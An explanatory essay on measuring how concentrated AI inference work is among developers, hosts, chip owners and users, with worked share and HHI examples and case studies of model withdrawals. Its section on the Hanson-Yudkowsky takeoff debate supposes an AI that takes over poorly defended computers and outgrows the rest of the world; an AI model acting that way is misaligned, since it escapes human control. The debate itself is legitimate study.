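# Measuring how concentrated running AI work is among providers

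## What is being measured, and why it differs from training compute and model quality

The concentration of running AI work is the extent to which a few companies or countries account for the work that AI models do when somebody runs them. It differs from the concentration of AI research and of the computing power used to build models. An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a large file of numbers, called parameters, plus the program that uses them. Training is the computation that produces or improves that file. Developers pass huge quantities of text, code and images through the model and adjust the parameters so that its predictions get better. The many experiments they run to find out how best to do this also count as training. Inference is running the trained model to produce output. It happens when somebody asks a chatbot for a recipe, and also when an engineer at the developer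 leaves the model writing test code overnight.

Both kinds of computation process tokens, the small units of text, code or image data that a model reads or writes. In English prose, a token averages roughly three quarters of a word. To answer a request, the model reads its tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. The program running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. For a given model, each token takes a broadly similar amount of arithmetic. This is one reason companies bill by the token, and it makes counting tokens the obvious first attempt at measuring how much work a model has done.

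Training and inference overlap a little. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training, the model attempts problems and the developer reinforces whatever led to success. The model generates enormous numbers of tokens in these attempts, using the same arithmetic as inference. But the developer uses the attempts only to improve the model, so those tokens belong under training.

### One training run, any number of copies

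A developer trains a model once and can then run any number of copies. Duplicating the file costs almost nothing, but running a copy requires chips with enough memory to hold the model and enough speed to use it. Many copies can share the same chips.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each training token, and inference takes about two per active parameter for each token the model reads or writes. Active parameters are those the model uses for each token, which in many large models are only a fraction of the total. A hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would therefore take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train and about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token to run. After it had processed 60 trillion tokens for users, running it would have taken as many operations as training it did, and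 the total would keep growing for as long as people used it. A rival that trained an identical model but found no customers would have used the same training compute and have almost no running work.

Suppose the training run lasted 100 days. The same chips, running inference at the same arithmetic rate, could process about 7 million tokens a second, enough for about 140,000 copies writing 50 tokens a second each. The real figure would probably be well below that, because producing text one token at a time tends to leave much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. The essay *The Next Decades Will Plausibly Be Completely Insane* projects the size of a future "AI population" in a similar way, from the hardware used for inference and how efficiently models run on it.

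A developer with a lot of training hardware can also do a lot of running if it chooses to use its chips that way. But the organisation that runs a model and answers requests with it, called the host, need not be the one that trained it. Some developers publish their model's parameters, which makes the model open-weight and lets anyone with suitable hardware run it. Others keep the parameters private but license a cloud company to answer requests with the model. A host needs chips and the right to use the model, and it can have both without having trained anything.

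Model quality doesn't measure how much work a model is doing. A test score describes how well a model does on a fixed set of problems, and it is the same whether one copy is running or a million. If the best model in the world runs as a single copy for one research team, it does very little of the world's AI work. Quality does affect how much each token is worth, and we return to it later for that reason.

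### Local and global takeoff

The measure is relevant to an older question about whether AI takeoff, a rapid advance far beyond AI systems' present abilities, would be local or global. A takeoff is local if one actor drives the advance and pulls far ahead of the rest of the world, and global if the advance spreads across many developers, firms and countries. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, debated this on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008. The e-book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* later collected their posts. "Foom" was their word for sudden, explosive growth in one system's abilities.

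In *Hard Takeoff*, a post from early December 2008, Yudkowsky compared an AI that rewrites its own algorithms to an investor who reinvests the returns on a bond. A constant investment gives steady growth, y = mt, while reinvestment gives exponential growth, dy/dt = my. He argued that a whole chain of such processes, fed back into itself, should either peter out quickly or run away, with little chance of growing at a pace people could keep up with. Speed alone does not make a takeoff local, since many systems might accelerate together. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, a day later, Yudkowsky argued that the compounding gains from an improvement would go to the system that made it. He noted that the AI projects of the time had incompatible designs, and that nobody bought ready-made "cognitive content" to plug into a new program. A system could change its own code far more easily than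 it could sell the change to another system built on different code.

Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and understood Yudkowsky to put it at over 10%. Hanson took an economist's view of progress, in which most tools need thousands of small insights that usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. In *Friendliness Factors* he listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor beats the others. Unequal resources and designs that depend on a few crucial choices widen the gap, while information leaks, shared standards and firms' need for one another's inputs narrow it. By *Wrapping Up*, on 7 December, he had decided that the main disagreement was about locality. He imagined a large community of AI developers with real customers, common standards and shared content,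 all trying to gain market share. He wrote that such a sector might grow very fast as a whole, but that it was hard to picture one project quickly getting far ahead of the others.

Hanson later came close to stating a measure. In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, he described a local explosion as one in which an initially small system quickly becomes vastly more powerful than the rest of the world combined. In a passage from his book *The Age of Em*, reproduced in Muehlhauser's *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016), the team behind the system starts with resources that are tiny on a global scale. If power can be added up across actors, a system with more power than everyone else combined holds over half of the total. A local takeoff in Hanson's sense is then a rise in the system's share of power from near zero to well past one half.

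It is hard to decide what quantity an actor's share should measure. If an actor's power in a takeoff would come mostly from the thinking that its AI systems do, then its share of running AI work is a reasonable candidate. A comment that Yudkowsky left under *Friendliness Factors* gives some support for looking at running capacity. He noted that more than one actor can use a good design unless patents prevent it, whereas an AI that had taken over poorly defended computers might then defend them against other AIs. Similarly, a chip that is busy with one actor's work is not available for another's. Other candidates include shares of training compute and of the best algorithms. A measure based on running work would miss the small team of the 2008 scenario, which would hold a negligible share right up to the moment its system took off.

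Whether statistics could detect a takeoff while it is happening also depends on its speed. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, few people today find an overnight takeoff plausible, but the process could unfold over months. Monthly or quarterly figures might detect a shift that slow while it was under way, but an overnight one would be over before anyone had compiled the numbers.

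### The formula and what it leaves open

An actor's share of running AI work is its weighted token count divided by the weighted total for all actors:

$$s_i = \frac{\sum_k w_k T_{ik}}{\sum_j \sum_k w_k T_{jk}}$$

Here $T_{ik}$ is the number of tokens of kind *k* that actor *i* accounts for in some period, and $w_k$ is the amount of useful work one token of that kind represents. The denominator sums over every actor *j*, including *i*. The kinds can be as coarse or as fine as the data allow, such as one kind per model, or separate kinds for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes. If every weight equals one, the formula gives a plain share of tokens.

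Measuring each provider's share of running AI work requires deciding whom to credit with the tokens. When a cloud company runs an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on behalf of a bank, the developer, the host and the bank each have some claim to the work, and the chips may belong to a fourth party. The tokens also need weights, because a small model that sorts email and a large one that checks a mathematical proof may process the same number in an hour, but few people would say they did equal amounts of work. The total should include every model that anyone is running, including those developers run for their own research and products, but outsiders may have figures only for the models developers run for outside users.

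The largest share shows how far ahead the leader is. Economists' standard measure of concentration across the whole field is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which grew out of a long-standing concern with monopoly. (*How lumpy AI services?* (Hanson, 2019) traces that concern to Marx and Engels, who expected one main monopolist to dominate each industry and the monopolists then to merge into a few giant firms.) The HHI is the sum of the squares of each actor's percentage share. A single firm with the whole market gives 100² = 10,000, four equal firms give 4 × 25² = 2,500, and a very large number of small firms gives a figure near zero. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same value, which is often easier to picture. Large firms dominate the result because shares are squared, so missing data on many tiny hosts changes the index little,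 but missing data on one large host can change it a lot.

### An example with three firms

A hypothetical world has only three AI firms, Alder, Birch and Cedar. Alder spends the most on training, much of it on experiments for an unreleased model. Birch has the best model on the market. Cedar has a cheaper, weaker model inside a very popular phone app.

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
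| Share of training compute, past year | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Best model's score on a common test | 78 | 84 | 70 |
| Tokens served per month | 120 trillion | 180 trillion | 300 trillion |
| Share of tokens served | 20% | 30% | 50% |

Together, the firms serve 600 trillion tokens a month. Cedar has the largest share, with 300 trillion, or 50%. The HHI for tokens is 20² + 30² + 50² = 400 + 900 + 2,500 = 3,800, equivalent to about 2.6 equal firms. The HHI for training compute is 4,450, so training is somewhat more concentrated than serving in this example, and a different firm has the largest share. Neither ranking could be worked out from the other, and the test scores would not help with either.

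The 50% depends on choices that the formula leaves open. The three examples below each change one choice, starting from the original figures. The weights could count a token from Alder's model as twice as much useful work as one from Cedar's, and a token from Birch's as three times as much. If 200 trillion of Cedar's tokens came from an open-weight model that Alder trained, they could be credited to Alder as the developer. If Alder ran a further 400 trillion tokens a month for its own researchers, those could be added to the total.

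| Method of counting | Alder | Birch | Cedar | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw tokens served, by host | 20.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 3,800 |
| Weighted by work per token | 22.2% | 50.0% | 27.8% | 3,765 |
| Credited to the developer | 53.3% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 4,022 |
| With internal use included | 52.0% | 18.0% | 30.0% | 3,928 |

Each change takes the lead away from Cedar, but the HHI hardly moves because it depends only on the sizes of the shares, not on which firm holds them. The HHI is therefore a poor substitute for the shares themselves when the question is whether one actor is pulling ahead.

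Outsiders cannot correct for internal tokens that nobody has disclosed, but they can put limits on the error. Coverage is the fraction of all running AI work that a data source captures. If a source has coverage *c*, and an actor holds a share *s* of the work within it, the actor's true share lies between *cs* (when none of the missing work is its own) and *cs* + (1 − *c*) (when all of it is). With Alder's internal tokens in the total, the figures for tokens served capture 600 trillion out of 1,000 trillion tokens, so coverage is 60%. Even an analyst who knew the coverage, but not whose tokens were missing, could only place Cedar's share between 30% and 70% and Alder's between 12% and 52%.

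## Deciding whose work it is: developer, host, chip owner or user

Even a complete count of tokens would not show whose work they represent. When an analyst at a bank asks an AI model to check a loan contract, the tokens could count as the work of the developer, the host, the chip owner or the bank. Crediting all four with the same tokens would make the shares add up to far more than 100%, so whoever compiles the figures has to pick one party for each token.

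The party to which AI work should be attributed depends on what is being measured. If the question is who could cut off the work, it should be attributed to the party whose refusal nobody else could get around. That is usually the developer if it keeps the model's parameters private, and the host if the model is open-weight. The host is also the right choice for measuring who could read the work or tamper with it, because requests and answers pass through its machines. If a government wants to know how much AI work it could commandeer in an emergency, the relevant party is whoever can redirect the hardware, either the chip owner or a tenant with a long lease. If the question is whose purposes the work serves, it should be attributed to the user who sets the task.

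### Claude through Amazon's cloud

Suppose the bank buys Claude through Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to models from several developers. Before any customer can use the model, Anthropic delivers it to AWS. According to AWS's documentation page *Data protection*, AWS then copies the developer's software into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and operates. Anthropic has no access to those accounts.

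The bank's program sends the contract and the question to Bedrock. AWS checks the bank's credentials, runs Claude on the text and returns the answer. It bills the bank, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Anthropic ordinarily sees neither the question nor the answer, because it cannot read Bedrock's logs. But AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting that lets AWS keep a customer's data and share it with the developer, and customers must turn it on to use certain models. AWS also restricts its own staff's access. Its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes a "zero operator access" design, with exceptions for particular models, and AWS may store or review inputs and outputs in limited circumstances. If work is assigned to whoever is able to read it, this work therefore counts as Amazon's, even if no one there reads it.

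The work is attributed to Anthropic because Anthropic can withdraw the model. But its control over the copies in Bedrock is contractual, since it cannot log in and delete them.

Amazon also offers Claude through a second route, Claude Platform on AWS. Customers log in with an AWS account and pay through an AWS bill, but Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* explains that Anthropic operates the service and processes the data outside AWS's boundary. Anthropic warns in its documentation that it might run the model outside AWS altogether for workspaces created before 18 September 2026. Two banks could therefore use the same model and get similar bills from Amazon, while Amazon is the host for one and Anthropic for the other. A figure for Claude sales "through AWS" could combine sales from both routes.

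### A DeepSeek model on an American host

An independent American host, such as Together or Fireworks, downloads one of DeepSeek's open-weight models, loads it onto chips it owns or rents, and sets a price. When the bank sends its contract, the host runs the model and returns the answer, and the bank pays the host. DeepSeek gets no money and no copy of the contract, and it cannot know that the request took place. AWS, which offers DeepSeek's R1 model in its cloud, likewise tells customers that the standalone model works independently of DeepSeek's data collection.

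A customer who rents a bare machine from AWS and loads the DeepSeek file onto it becomes the host, and Amazon is then only the chip owner. AWS says the controls it recommends for restricting DeepSeek models do not apply to copies that customers import or run directly on rented machines.

| Question | Claude on Bedrock | DeepSeek model on an independent host |
|---|---|---|
| Who can withdraw the work? | Anthropic | The host |
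| Who can read or alter it? | Amazon | The host |
| Who can redirect the hardware? | Amazon | The host, or whoever rents it the chips |
| Who sets the task? | The bank | The bank |

The following example uses invented volumes to show how this affects the totals. Suppose that in one day Anthropic itself runs 40 trillion tokens of Claude, half on chips rented from Amazon and half on chips rented from Google. Amazon runs another 30 trillion on Bedrock. DeepSeek runs 20 trillion tokens on its own chips, and an independent host runs 10 trillion tokens of DeepSeek's models on chips it owns.

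| Credit goes to whoever can | Anthropic | Amazon | Google | DeepSeek | Independent host | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the work | 70% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 10% | 5,400 |
| Read or alter it | 40% | 30% | 0% | 20% | 10% | 3,000 |
| Redirect the hardware | 0% | 50% | 20% | 20% | 10% | 3,400 |

If users get the credit, all five firms drop to zero apart from their own use. An analyst could also credit DeepSeek with everything its models do, which would raise its share to 30% and the HHI to 5,800. That would fairly measure how far DeepSeek's research has spread, but DeepSeek has no control over the extra 10 points.

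Crediting hosts could move up to 48% of Anthropic's work, measured by revenue, to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, an article on the prospectus for Anthropic's public share sale, puts the portion of its revenue that came through the cloud companies' marketplaces at 48% in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The amount that would move is probably lower, because customers also pay Amazon for the version of Claude that Anthropic runs itself.

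The hardware row needs the most care, because a chip's legal owner may have no say in how it is used. In some of the deals that Hindustan Times describes, a company created for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic. The first such deal raised $35 billion. Such a company is unlikely to redirect the chips while the lease lasts, and Anthropic would decide from day to day whether they train models or run them. It therefore makes more sense to credit the chips to the company renting them when the question is about the next few months, although the owner matters more over ten years.

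### Two attempts to cut off access

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, the company received a US government order that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it would disable both models for every customer, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had a script send Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, and the first failure came at 9:59 pm Eastern, less than five hours after the order arrived.

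The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access through its own services the next day. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to re-enable the model on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible, so the suspension had evidently covered those copies too. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complied but disputed the reasons, and said several weaker models could find the same software flaws.

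This is good evidence that the developer of a private model can withdraw it quickly, even from other companies' machines. It is also evidence that a government can make the developer do so. That is a reason to count the work of American private models as part of the United States' share when measuring shares by country, wherever the customers are.

In the second case, the customer had a new owner. SpaceX, whose AI business competes with OpenAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of the company behind the coding tool Cursor on 14 August 2026. On 28 August, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to end its contract to supply models to Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that the contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of control, and that it was giving the longest notice allowed.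 It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, and that it would withhold future models from Cursor in the meantime.

OpenAI never shut off access. It extended access past the deadline and announced a new agreement on 2 December, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. The tool, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build, would keep OpenAI's models and gain newer ones, including OpenAI's flagship, Astra. OpenAI also got stronger protections over how SpaceX could use the models and their output, possibly in return.

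Cursor would probably have survived the loss. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of its user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. The same article mentioned that Cursor's users could work around the withdrawal by reaching OpenAI's models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) noted that they could also keep using supported models by signing up with OpenAI directly. A developer's share under the withdrawal rule is therefore the amount of work it could stop supplying. The damage could be much smaller, depending on how easily customers could switch to something else.

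Developers routinely withdraw older models. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists the original GPT-5 models for removal from OpenAI's API on 11 December 2026. Amazon and Google set their own retirement schedules for Claude, so a model can have a different end date on their clouds than on Anthropic's own service.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

DeepSeek could not have done to its published models what Anthropic did to Fable 5. Once others have copied a model, DeepSeek cannot make them delete it, and requests to independent hosts do not pass through its systems. A government could order hosts on its territory to stop, but it would have to find each one, and hosts abroad could continue. DeepSeek can still decline to publish its next model.

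The host keeps its control over the service when a developer publishes the weights. It can still refuse a customer, shut the service down, cut the customer's text short or answer with a cheaper model than the one requested. Intermediaries do some of these things. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested 10 commercial gateways, services that pass on requests for many developers' models. They sent each gateway mathematics, science, general-knowledge and geography questions. They trained classifiers to identify which model had written the answers from features such as correctness and the number of reasoning steps. They also held 25-turn conversations to check whether a gateway had quietly dropped earlier text. They found silent model substitutions, poor retention of earlier turns and charges that differed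 from the advertised prices.

Substituting a cheaper model for the one a customer chose is a problem for measurement as well as for the customer. If a gateway records the request under the chosen model's name, it credits the tokens to the wrong developer.

Developers can also alter the work by changing the model or the filters around it. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic retreated from hidden limits on the model's abilities within a day or so of its release, after AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". When Fable 5 returned in July, it had a new filter that passed blocked requests to an older model and told the user. The case for crediting the host under this rule is that a developer without access to the host's machines can change the model for everyone but cannot single out one bank's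 loan contract.

A customer who distrusts the host of an open-weight model can move the model to another host or run it in-house, so the host has less power to withdraw the work than Anthropic has with Claude. The independent host in the table above could withdraw its 10%, but its customers could soon run the same model elsewhere if another host had spare chips.

### Partners that are also rivals

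Counting each company separately may understate concentration if some of them act together. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", according to Hindustan Times. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and both have promised more if Anthropic meets certain conditions. Daily Sabah reports a lower figure for Amazon, at least $13 billion with up to $20 billion to come, but both reports imply the same eventual total of $33 billion. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on computing with Amazon, $114.5 billion with Google and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. All three resell Claude and also build or sell competing models. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that they can see its commercial terms and might favour their own models.

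Grouping Anthropic with Amazon can change which provider ranks first. Vantage's *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026) estimates what each host bills through OpenRouter, a platform that passes on requests from a small and unrepresentative part of the market. In the estimates for 27 November 2026, OpenAI clearly leads Anthropic when each host is counted separately.

| Grouping | Anthropic's side | OpenAI's side |
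|---|---|---|
| Each row alone | 17.0% | 26.4% |
| Anthropic plus Claude Platform on AWS | 23.5% | 26.4% |
| The same, plus Amazon Bedrock | 29.4% | 26.4% |
| The same, with OpenAI plus Microsoft's Azure | 29.4% | 28.4% |

The first change is a correction, since Anthropic runs Claude Platform on AWS. Adding Bedrock is a judgement about the partnership, and it puts Anthropic's side ahead. The last two rows are rough, because Bedrock and Azure also run models from other developers. Grouping always raises the HHI as well. If two firms have shares of *a* and *b* per cent, treating them as one adds

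$$(a+b)^2 - a^2 - b^2 = 2ab$$

to the index, which here comes to 2 × 23.5 × 5.9, or about 277 points.

Grouping two partners is right only if one could direct the other. Amazon's stake does not seem to give it that power over Anthropic. Daily Sabah reports that after the listing a majority of Anthropic's seven co-founders will control 50.1% of the votes on key matters, and that an independent body elects most of the board. Google also backs Anthropic, and Microsoft supplies Anthropic while owning a large stake in OpenAI, so grouping every pair of partners would put all five companies into one bloc even though they compete for the same customers. It seems better to treat the separate share as the main estimate and the grouped share as an upper limit, for the case where one partner gains control of another.

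### The case for crediting users

A company that runs no models can still direct a great deal of AI work. The bank, rather than Anthropic or Amazon, decided to have its contract checked, and the bank gets the benefit. A ranking of developers could therefore leave out the organisations that gain most from AI labour.

Meta, for example, develops models that compete with Claude, but the AI analyst Alan Thompson (2026) lists an April 2026 report that its staff used 60.2 trillion Claude tokens in 30 days, or about 2 trillion a day. Thompson's tracker mixes company disclosures, press reports and his own estimates. This figure is second-hand and unconfirmed, and should carry little weight until Meta or Anthropic publishes one. If it is roughly right, Anthropic could have cut off Meta's access, but Meta chose what to use Claude for. Some of that use may have been for Meta's own AI research, which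 a count by developer would attribute to Anthropic.

Users are generally much less concentrated than developers. Nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, and Hindustan Times puts the top five customers at about 25% of revenue. If those five spent equal amounts and every other customer's share were tiny, the HHI for Anthropic's customers would be 5 × 5² = 125. If one customer accounted for nearly all of the 25%, the HHI would be about 625. Both figures are far below what one would expect for developers.

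The user is often hard to identify. Cursor buys tokens from model developers, but the programmers who use Cursor set most of the tasks, and they may be working for someone else. Sales records usually list only the first buyer. A count by user would need data from Cursor and every other company that builds a product on another company's model, and few of them publish any.

The problem goes away when a developer uses its own model. Thompson also lists a report that one OpenAI employee used 603 billion tokens in 30 days, about 1% of the figure for all of Meta's staff. Assuming OpenAI ran the model itself, it could withdraw the work, read it and set the task, leaving only the ownership of the chips in doubt.

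## Choosing a unit: why tokens are not equal amounts of work

Some tokens represent far more work than others, although the simplest way to weight them in the share formula is to count them all equally. Their prices also differ. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, collected the listed prices of 318 models in March 2026 and found that a million input tokens cost from one cent to $150.

### Tokenizers

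A tokenizer is the program that cuts text into tokens before a model reads it. Each developer builds its own from a fixed vocabulary of fragments, usually ones that appear often in a large sample of text, so common words take one token each and rarer words take several. According to *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026), Claude's tokenizer splits "antidisestablishmentarianism" into nine tokens, while Gemini's and Grok's split it into five.

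Such differences don't average out over longer texts. Serval (2026), in *The Invisible Language Tax*, ran 1,997 sentences of English news through seven current tokenizers. Claude's produced about 84,000 tokens, and the others between 52,000 and 54,000. If Anthropic and a rival each processed this text once, Anthropic would get about 61% of the tokens for half of the work. (Claude's tokenizer is private, so Serval used Anthropic's counting service, which Anthropic describes as an estimate.)

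The gaps are wider in other languages. The same sentences take 1.3 times as many tokens in Hindi as in English with Google's Gemma 3 tokenizer, and 4.6 times as many with Alibaba's Qwen3 tokenizer. A developer can also change its own count by changing its tokenizer. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) reports that the tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o needs about a third as many tokens for Hindi as the one in GPT-4. The switch would therefore have cut OpenAI's token total for the same Hindi conversations by about two thirds.

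Differences between tokenizers are the easiest inequality to correct. An analyst can run the same text through each tokenizer and scale the counts, but the right factor depends on the mix of languages and code, which providers seldom publish.

### Reading, re-reading and writing

An output token takes about as much arithmetic as an input token but occupies the chips for longer. A model can process all the input tokens in a request at once, but the chips must fetch its parameters from memory again for each output token. Developers therefore charge more for output. *PCF All The Way Down* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* (2026) gives output prices that are a little over three times input prices for GLM and Qwen models, and exactly three times for DeepSeek's.

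The weight of an output token relative to an input token can decide which of two jobs counts as larger. Suppose one job reads 100,000 tokens and writes 1,000, while another reads 10,000 and writes 20,000. If an output token counts as three input tokens, the first job is larger, at 103,000 units against 70,000. If it counts as five, the second is slightly larger, at 110,000 against 105,000. *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) proves more generally that the ranking of two tasks by token cost can depend on the price ratio.

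Re-reading distorts the count much more. An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. At each step, the program running the agent usually sends the model the entire history of the task again. If each of *n* steps adds *k* tokens to the history, the model's total input is

$$k(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

A task with 40 steps that each add 5,000 tokens comes to 4.1 million input tokens, of which only 200,000 are new. The host can cache the results of its earlier calculations and skip most of the arithmetic for the other 3.9 million. It typically charges much less for cached tokens. GPT-6 Sol's cached price is a tenth of its normal input price, and *When to Compile a Computer-Use Agent?* lists cached prices from about 3% of the normal price for DeepSeek to 20% for GLM.

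*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) measured the effect in 2,700 runs of a coding agent. The agent used Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, to fix five software bugs. The cache supplied 96.3% of the input. The shares below for cached and fresh tokens are calculated from that rate and the published share for output.

| Kind of token | Share of tokens | Share of cost |
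|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 93.7% | 35.5% |
| Fresh input | 3.6% | 13.4% |
| Output | 2.7% | 51.1% |

Leaving out cached tokens would cut this agent's token count to about a sixteenth. That figure comes from only five tasks on one model, but Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report cache rates above 95% for a much larger collection of coding-agent sessions. A provider whose customers mostly run coding agents could therefore have a much higher token count than a chatbot provider while doing no more new reading and writing.

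### Hidden reasoning, images and model size

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Users often can't see these reasoning tokens but pay for them as output. In an experiment on choosing emojis for short texts, *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) found that xAI's Grok-4-Fast used about 295 output tokens per item to produce fewer than three emojis, while the other seven systems used between 1.4 and 4.4 tokens per emoji. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* cites a 2025 analysis in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model, used about 17 times as many tokens per request as the previous version.

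Reasoning tokens can be well worth their cost on a hard problem but may add little on easier ones. Smékal ran each bug fix at three levels of reasoning effort, and the average cost rose from 12 cents at the lowest to 56 cents at the highest. On four of the five bugs, the agent succeeded in at least 98% of all runs, so most of the extra reasoning there cannot have improved the results much. Spending also varied between runs with the same task and settings, typically by a factor of about 1.3 either way.

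To read an image, a model cuts it into patches and converts them into tokens. The number of tokens depends on the resolution and the developer's settings. A hypothetical system that samples one frame a second and uses 250 tokens per frame would turn an hour of video into 900,000 tokens, about as many as in 675,000 words of English. Some image generators do not write tokens one after another, so their developers have to invent a conversion or leave the images out of their token counts. According to The Decoder, Google does not list images, audio or video separately in its totals, so outsiders cannot tell how much they add.

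Models also differ in how much arithmetic they do per token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5, but Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's growth, estimates that it uses between 50 billion and 300 billion parameters for each token. If so, a GPT-5 token takes between 1.4 and 8 times as much arithmetic as a DeepSeek-V3 token.

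### Four possible weights

Raw token counts need no further assumptions, and they are often the only figure a provider discloses. They work reasonably well for tracking one model over a few months if its customers keep using it in the same way. In comparisons between providers, the differences described above can easily outweigh the difference in work.

Weighting by arithmetic counts about two operations per active parameter for every token except cached ones. This shows how much of the world's AI hardware a provider's work occupies, and it covers free users and internal use, which have no price. But it gives more weight to less efficient models. If two developers offer equally good models and one uses half the active parameters, that developer is counted as doing half as much work for the same answers. The estimate for GPT-5 also spans a sixfold range, so any share based on it is uncertain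 too.

Arithmetic capacity is an incomplete measure even of hardware, because memory and the connections between chips also limit how fast models run. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity for the low-precision, 8-bit arithmetic common in inference grew 2.6-fold.

Prices reflect most of the differences between tokens. A customer who pays 25 times as much for one model as for another presumably expects more from it, and the bill for a whole document reflects the tokenizer, the cache and any hidden reasoning. But prices also include margins and subsidies. *Scout Before You Route* (2026) found that different hosts billed between 17 and 60 cents per million output tokens for the same open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Weighting tokens by price would therefore count 3.5 times as much work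 per token for the most expensive host as for the cheapest.

Du argues that the high price of early reasoning models reflected market power. DeepSeek's R1 entered at 55 cents per million input tokens in early 2025, when OpenAI's o1 cost $15, and Du reasons that if reasoning were inherently expensive, no firm could have sold it profitably at R1's price. This argument assumes, without establishing, that DeepSeek made a profit and that the two models were equivalent. But if DeepSeek sold R1 at a loss, price would be just as poor a measure of work.

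List prices can also change for reasons unrelated to the model. The Signal, a newsletter, reports that DeepSeek began charging twice as much for its V4-Pro model at peak hours as at other times. The prices customers pay can also differ from list prices. Fortune (2026) reported data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, in which the effective price for American businesses fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March to 68 cents. Part of the fall may have come from customers switching to cheaper models, since the most advanced models' share of usage was also dropping.

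Completed tasks are the unit closest to what people mean by useful work. A more capable model may need fewer attempts and steps, so it can appear to do less work when measured in tokens. According to The Signal, the research company AlphaSense tried models on 246 tasks and found that expensive American models finished complex work for less money in total than cheap Chinese ones. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) suggests the opposite for a set of data-analysis tasks. At list prices, one run cost $8.46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 cents with GLM, a difference of about 150 times. A fair comparison would also need each model's success rate, but GLM would have to fail almost every time to cost more per completed task.

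The choice of tasks therefore matters greatly, and sellers have an interest in it. Longport's *OpenAI and Anthropic Launch New Metric* describes both companies urging customers to compare costs per task instead of per token, which would favour their high-priced models. Nobody has a count of the tasks that all models complete. Even with one, an analyst would have to decide how many corrected typos equal a mathematical proof, so the original weighting problem would remain.

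### A tenfold lead that disappears

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna is a small, cheap model, and its GPT-5.6 Sol is a large, expensive one. *There's not enough AI*, an investor's blog post, gives their prices from 30 July 2026. Luna cost $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, while Sol cost $5 and $30, 25 times as much for both. OpenAI had just cut Luna's price by 80%, so the ratio before the cut was 5 to 1, assuming Sol's price stayed the same.

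Suppose one host runs only Luna and another runs only Sol. The Luna host processes 10 trillion tokens a month and the Sol host 1 trillion, with the same mix of input and output. OpenAI has not published either model's active parameters, and no public source gives their tokens per completed task, so the rows for arithmetic and tasks use assumed ratios.

| Weight | Luna host | Sol host |
|---|---|---|
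| Raw tokens | 90.9% | 9.1% |
| Arithmetic, if Sol has 5 times Luna's active parameters | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Arithmetic, if Sol has 20 times Luna's active parameters | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Price before Luna's cut | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Price after Luna's cut | 28.6% | 71.4% |
| Completed tasks, if Luna needs 4 times as many tokens | 71.4% | 28.6% |

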